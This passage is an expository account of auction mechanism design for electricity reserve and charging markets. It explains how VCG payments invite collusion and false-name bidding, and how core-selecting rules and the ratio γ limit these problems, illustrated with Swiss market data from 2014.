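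With honest bids, the secondary reserve wins and receives $600, the cost of the cheapest tertiary pair ($350 plus $250). If the two sellers in that pair both bid zero instead, they win and receive $400 each, for a joint profit of $200. Positive reserve can displace the secondary offer only if the operator also gets negative reserve, so each seller's low bid makes the other's offer more valuable.

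The manipulation depends on one purchase being able to meet two requirements. If 100 MW of secondary reserve could replace either kind of tertiary reserve but not both, the operator would need 200 MW in total. The truthful offers of $350 and $250 would then win, and their sellers would receive $400 each. Karaca proves that rising costs still suffice for several products when the platform's requirements have a mathematical structure that excludes cases like the first example.

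The two-stage market raises a further difficulty because the proof for one auction moves quantities between sellers while keeping the total fixed, but Swissgrid can change the weekly total by planning to buy more or less each day. Sessa and colleagues report that, with continuous bids and a simplified form of the 0.2% requirement, they could show that existing sellers sell no more when a new one joins, but they had not established that payoffs are monotone. Karaca's later calculations with Swiss bids from 2014 produced a VCG outcome outside the core, so collusion and the use of false identities are a real possibility in the Swiss market.

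### Consecutive hours as complements

The same problem arises when the platform sells. Two time slots are substitutes for a buyer if a higher price for one never reduces the buyer's demand for the other, as when a driver needs one hour of charging at any time in the evening. They are complements if a higher price for one can make the buyer give up the other as well, as when a bus operator's charger is useful only if it runs for two consecutive hours.

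Ausubel and Milgrom's example with radio licences works equally well with charging hours. The bus operator values two consecutive hours at 20 and a single hour at nothing. Two drivers value one hour at 5 each. With honest bids, the bus operator wins both hours and pays 10. If the drivers bid 20 each, they win. Without the first driver, the highest total bid for the two hours would be 20, which equals the second driver's winning bid, so the first driver pays nothing. The second driver pays nothing for the same reason. Each gains 5, the value of the schedule falls from 20 to 10, and the platform loses all its revenue. A single user who values each hour at 5 could do the same by bidding under two names.

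If the bus operator had valued each hour separately at 10, each driver would have displaced a use worth 10 and so paid 10 for an hour worth 5 to them.

Revenue can fall to zero even when everyone bids honestly. If each driver really did value an hour at 20, the platform would earn nothing, but it would earn 20 if one of them did not bid.

Ausubel and Milgrom prove that if the slots are substitutes for every bidder, the VCG outcome is in the core, losing bidders cannot profit by colluding, and no bidder can profit by using false names. But if bidders may have any values that add up across slots, and even one possible value function violates the substitutes condition, then there are combinations of bidders for which each manipulation is profitable. A platform that does not know its bidders' values in advance cannot rule out such combinations. They are plausible in time-coupled markets, where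 start-up costs and minimum running times make neighbouring slots complements.

### What a bidder with several names has to know

In *Optimal Shill Bidding in the VCG Mechanism*, Sher (2008) asks how a bidder who knew its rivals' combined bid would best use false names. In Sher's example, again recast in terms of charging hours, Bob values one hour at 1 and both at 4, and Ann values each hour at 1.50. If both bid honestly, Bob wins both hours. Ann can instead enter under two names, each bidding 3.50 for a different hour. Each name wins its hour and pays 1, so Ann pays 2 for hours worth 3 to her.

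Ann can lose money with this plan if she has misjudged Bob. Suppose he values a single hour at 3 and both at 4. Her two names still win, but each now pays 3, and she loses 3 overall. An honest bid would have won her one hour at a price of 1, for a gain of 0.50. Sher proves that no strategy is dominant once false names are possible, so whether honest bidding is better depends on the rivals.

When a bidder's rivals treat all items as complements, the bidder's best use of false names is to bid under a separate name for each item it wants. With a mixture of substitutes and complements, finding the best way to split bids among false names can be computationally hard. This offers some protection, though a bidder can profit without finding the best split.

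Bidders can have an incentive to merge as well as to split. For example, two drivers who each bid 20 for one hour might pay a different total if they merged into one company that bid 40 for both hours.

| Rival's value for one hour | Rival's value for both hours | Two separate drivers pay | One company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 14 | 20 | 14 |

A bidder pays less by splitting into several identities when its rivals value the items as complements, and by merging with other bidders when its rivals value them as substitutes. Sher shows that both incentives vanish only when the rivals' values are additive. Under the substitutes condition, bidders therefore gain nothing from using false names but can gain by combining, as Vickrey had already noticed of large firms in his marketing agency.

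False names can be especially profitable in markets where people both buy and sell. Suppose someone with no battery enters as a seller of 1 kWh at no cost and, under a second name, as a buyer who values it at 100. If nobody else is trading, the platform matches the two. The buyer pays the seller's cost of zero and the seller receives the buyer's value of 100, so the person gains 100 without supplying any energy. Karaca proves that in a two-sided market VCG can satisfy the general condition for core outcomes only if no trade ever takes place.

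### Collusion among winners

Rising costs and substitutes protect the platform from bidders who would lose if they bid honestly, but do not stop winners from helping each other. Sher notes that VCG bidders nearly always have an incentive to suppress one another's losing bids, because those bids set the prices. In a second-price auction with bids of 10 and 8, the loser can bid zero at no cost, and the winner saves 8.

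In the market with two batteries and two slots, one seller can raise the other's payment by changing a single unused quote. Seller A has costs of 4 and 5 in the two slots, seller B has costs of 6 and 10, and the grid charges 12. B serves slot 1 and A serves slot 2. Without B, the cheapest schedule would put A in slot 1 and the grid in slot 2, at a cost of 16. B is paid that amount minus A's cost of 5 in slot 2, or 11. If A raises its quote for slot 1 from 4 to 5, the schedule stays the same and A still receives 12. But the cheapest schedule without B now costs 17, so B's payment rises to 12.

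A gains nothing directly from helping B, but it loses nothing either. The two batteries satisfy the substitutes condition and the honest VCG outcome is in the core, so neither property prevents this help.

Winners can also gain by lowering their bids together if a rival sells only a large block. In Karaca's 800 MW auction, two sellers who each offer 400 MW at their true cost beat a third who offers only the full 800 MW, for $600. The winners receive $200 and $500. If both bid zero instead, each receives $600. If the third seller had also offered 400 MW for $300, the two winners would have received only $300 each by bidding zero, which is less than the second winner's cost of $400.

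No payment rule can protect a platform from every group of colluding bidders because, as Karaca points out, all the sellers in a market can always raise their bids together.

### When the same bidders return

Repetition makes it easier for winners to exchange favours. Suppose the two batteries' costs swap each day, so that each is in A's position every other day. Each can then raise its unused quote on its days in that position and receive an extra cent on the other days. They need not talk or share money, because B can infer from its own payment whether A has done its part, as long as costs and the grid price remain stable. If A stops, B can stop too. The only risk is that B drops out unexpectedly. A's false quote may then place A in slot 2 instead of slot 1 and cost it 1.

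Under the Swiss rules, a plant can also raise its weekly payment by bidding high in the daily auctions the week before, because Swissgrid uses past daily bids to estimate what later purchases will cost. Suppose that without the plant's 20 MW, Swissgrid would buy 20 MW more in the daily auctions. If the plant's high daily bids raise the forecast price by 100 francs per MW, its VCG payment rises by 2,000 francs, even if its weekly report is honest. The proof that honest reporting is a dominant strategy treats the forecast as given, so it does not cover this strategy.

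Sessa and colleagues did not model how plants would adapt their bids from week to week. Karaca mentions earlier work on no-regret algorithms that learn to bid from partial market data under pay-as-bid, core-selecting and VCG payments. In the long run, these algorithms do about as well as the best single bid would have done in hindsight. When all bidders use them, their behaviour approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, where no bidder would gain on average by committing to one fixed bid instead.

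That result leaves open whether algorithms would learn to bid honestly or to collude. Four zero bids for 200 MW each form such an equilibrium, since no plant can gain by changing its own bid. A's inflated quote also forms one.

### What VCG would have cost in one week of 2014

Sessa and colleagues recalculated the weekly auction for week 46 of 2014, in which 21 plants bid for secondary reserves, 25 for positive tertiary reserves and 21 for negative tertiary reserves. For the daily auctions, they used the previous week's prices and those prices raised and lowered by 20%. Swissgrid's method selected 409 MW of secondary reserve, 100 MW of positive tertiary reserve and 114 MW of negative tertiary reserve.

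| Calculation | Pay-as-bid, million francs | VCG, million francs |
|---|---|---|
| Original bids | 2.29 | 2.53 |
| Bids scaled to 90% | 2.06 | 2.28 |
| Bids scaled to 90%, quantities fixed in advance | 2.06 | 7.97 |

For the same bids, VCG never costs less than pay-as-bid, because it pays each winner its bid plus the amount by which that bid lowers the total cost. But the bids would differ, because plants have a reason to inflate them only under pay-as-bid. If true costs were 90% of the actual bids, VCG with honest bids would have cost 2.28 million francs, slightly less than the 2.29 million under the existing pay-as-bid rule.

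The 90% figure is an assumption, and it is very close to the break-even point. VCG is cheaper only if true costs were below about 91% of the bids, which means plants had added more than about 10% to their costs. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they had. The comparison also assumes that no plants would have colluded under VCG.

The third calculation assumes that Swissgrid knew the right quantities beforehand and had to buy exactly those amounts in the weekly auction. The winners and their bids are the same, but the VCG total is about three and a half times as high because each winner is harder to replace when the calculation removes it. Swissgrid can no longer shift between types of reserve or wait for the daily auctions, as it could with flexible quantities, so it has to fill each gap from the remaining weekly bids, many of which come in indivisible blocks. Karaca counts 28 winners,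 so the average saving that VCG credits to a winner rises from about 8,000 francs to about 210,000.

The proof that losing bidders can't profit by colluding, and that no bidder can profit by using false names, works best for a simple auction with fixed quantities. But on the Swiss bids, fixing the quantities makes VCG far too expensive. The second stage keeps the payments close to the bids, though it complicates the proof.

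### Payments chosen from the core

A platform can instead choose payments that always lie in the core. Each winner receives its bid plus a bonus, and the total bonus of any group of winners may not exceed what that group saves the platform. Paying winners only their bids meets this condition. Karaca proposes paying the largest total bonus that meets it, and breaking ties by choosing the payments closest to the VCG payments. When the VCG outcome is in the core, the two rules give the same payments.

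Together, the four zero bids save 40,000 francs, so each earns 10,000 under this rule. Plants with costs of 15,000 would each lose 5,000. More generally, Karaca proves that bidders who would lose with honest bids cannot jointly profit from false ones, whatever the market's constraints. In a small network simulation, two losing generators that bid zero gained $10 each under VCG and lost $60 each under the core-selecting rule.

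With this protection, a plant can gain by bidding above its true cost. Suppose each of the four small plants has a true cost of 5,000. If all bid truthfully, together they save the operator 40,000 − 20,000 = 20,000, so each receives a bonus of 5,000. But if one of them bids just under 25,000, the four bids still total just under 40,000. That plant wins, receives roughly its bid, and makes a profit of almost 20,000, close to its VCG profit. If a second plant does the same, the four bids total almost 60,000, and the large plant wins at twice the small plants' true total cost.

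Karaca proves that a bidder can gain from lying at most its VCG profit minus its core-selecting profit. The proposed rule minimizes the sum of these possible gains among core-selecting rules when everyone else is honest. The guarantee is looser for false names. A bidder may earn more by using them than by bidding honestly, but never more than its honest VCG profit.

On the original Swiss bids, payments total 2.293 million francs under pay-as-bid, 2.437 million under the core-selecting rule and 2.529 million under VCG. If those bids were the true costs, the possible gains from lying under the core-selecting rule would add up to 92,000 francs, about 4% of the payments. The average incentive to lie is therefore small, though it may be much larger for some plants. Checking the core condition for every group of the 28 winners would take 68 years. Karaca's algorithm adds a condition only when the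 current payments violate it, and finishes in 11 minutes.

This rule can give sellers different prices for the same product, which bidders may resent and the law may forbid. Karaca shows that ordinary market-clearing prices, where they exist, are also core-selecting. A market with uniform prices therefore already protects against collusion among losing bidders, though, like this rule, it is not truthful.

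Ausubel and Milgrom, in *Ascending Proxy Auctions*, reach the core by a different procedure, designed mainly for sales. Each buyer reports its values to a software agent, which bids for it in rounds. After each round, the seller provisionally accepts the best combination of bids and the losing buyers' agents can raise theirs. The auction ends when no agent raises its bid. The result is in the core given the reported values, and it matches VCG when the items are substitutes and no buyer runs out of money. For the two charging hours, drivers who each report a value of 20 would together have to outbid the bus operator's 20, so they would pay about 10 each, a loss for any driver whose true value is 5.

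### How much a losing ring can gain under VCG

An operator that wants to keep honest reporting as a dominant strategy may prefer to accept some risk of collusion, provided that it can measure the risk. Karaca and Kamgarpour (2018), in *Exploiting Weak Supermodularity for Coalition-Proof Mechanisms*, define a ratio γ for this purpose. It is the largest number for which

γ × Σ [C(−i) − C] ≤ C(−G) − C

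holds for every group G, every set of participants and all possible bids. A ratio of 1 means that the VCG outcome is always in the core. If D is the amount by which a losing ring's false bids lower the apparent total cost, the ring's joint profit is at most

(1/γ − 1) × D.

A similar limit applies to what a bidder can gain from false names, over and above its profit from one honest bid.

The four zero bids lower the apparent cost by 40,000 francs, while the savings of the individual plants add up to 160,000, so γ is at most ¼ in that market. If γ is ¼, the limit is 3 × 40,000 = 120,000 francs. Four plants whose true costs totalled just over 40,000 francs would gain almost 120,000.

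The ratio γ is never lower than 1/k, where k is the largest number of bidders the platform could lose and still meet demand. This is a weak guarantee in a market with many sellers, so Karaca and Kamgarpour estimated γ for three standard test networks. In one with 14 nodes and two tightly limited lines, γ was about 0.76, and two losing generators could gain at most $1,296, or 11% of all VCG payments. In a network with 118 nodes and no line limits, γ was 1, and two losing generators that bid zero together lost $439.80. Limits on two lines reduced γ to 0.92.

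These estimates come from randomly generated bids, which can miss the worst case, so the true ratios may be lower and the possible gains larger. However, colluding bidders would usually need to know the grid's constraints and their rivals' bids to come close to the limit. Neither the ratio nor the core-selecting rule limits how much winners can help one another. In the two-battery market, such help required changing only a quote that A never expected to use.
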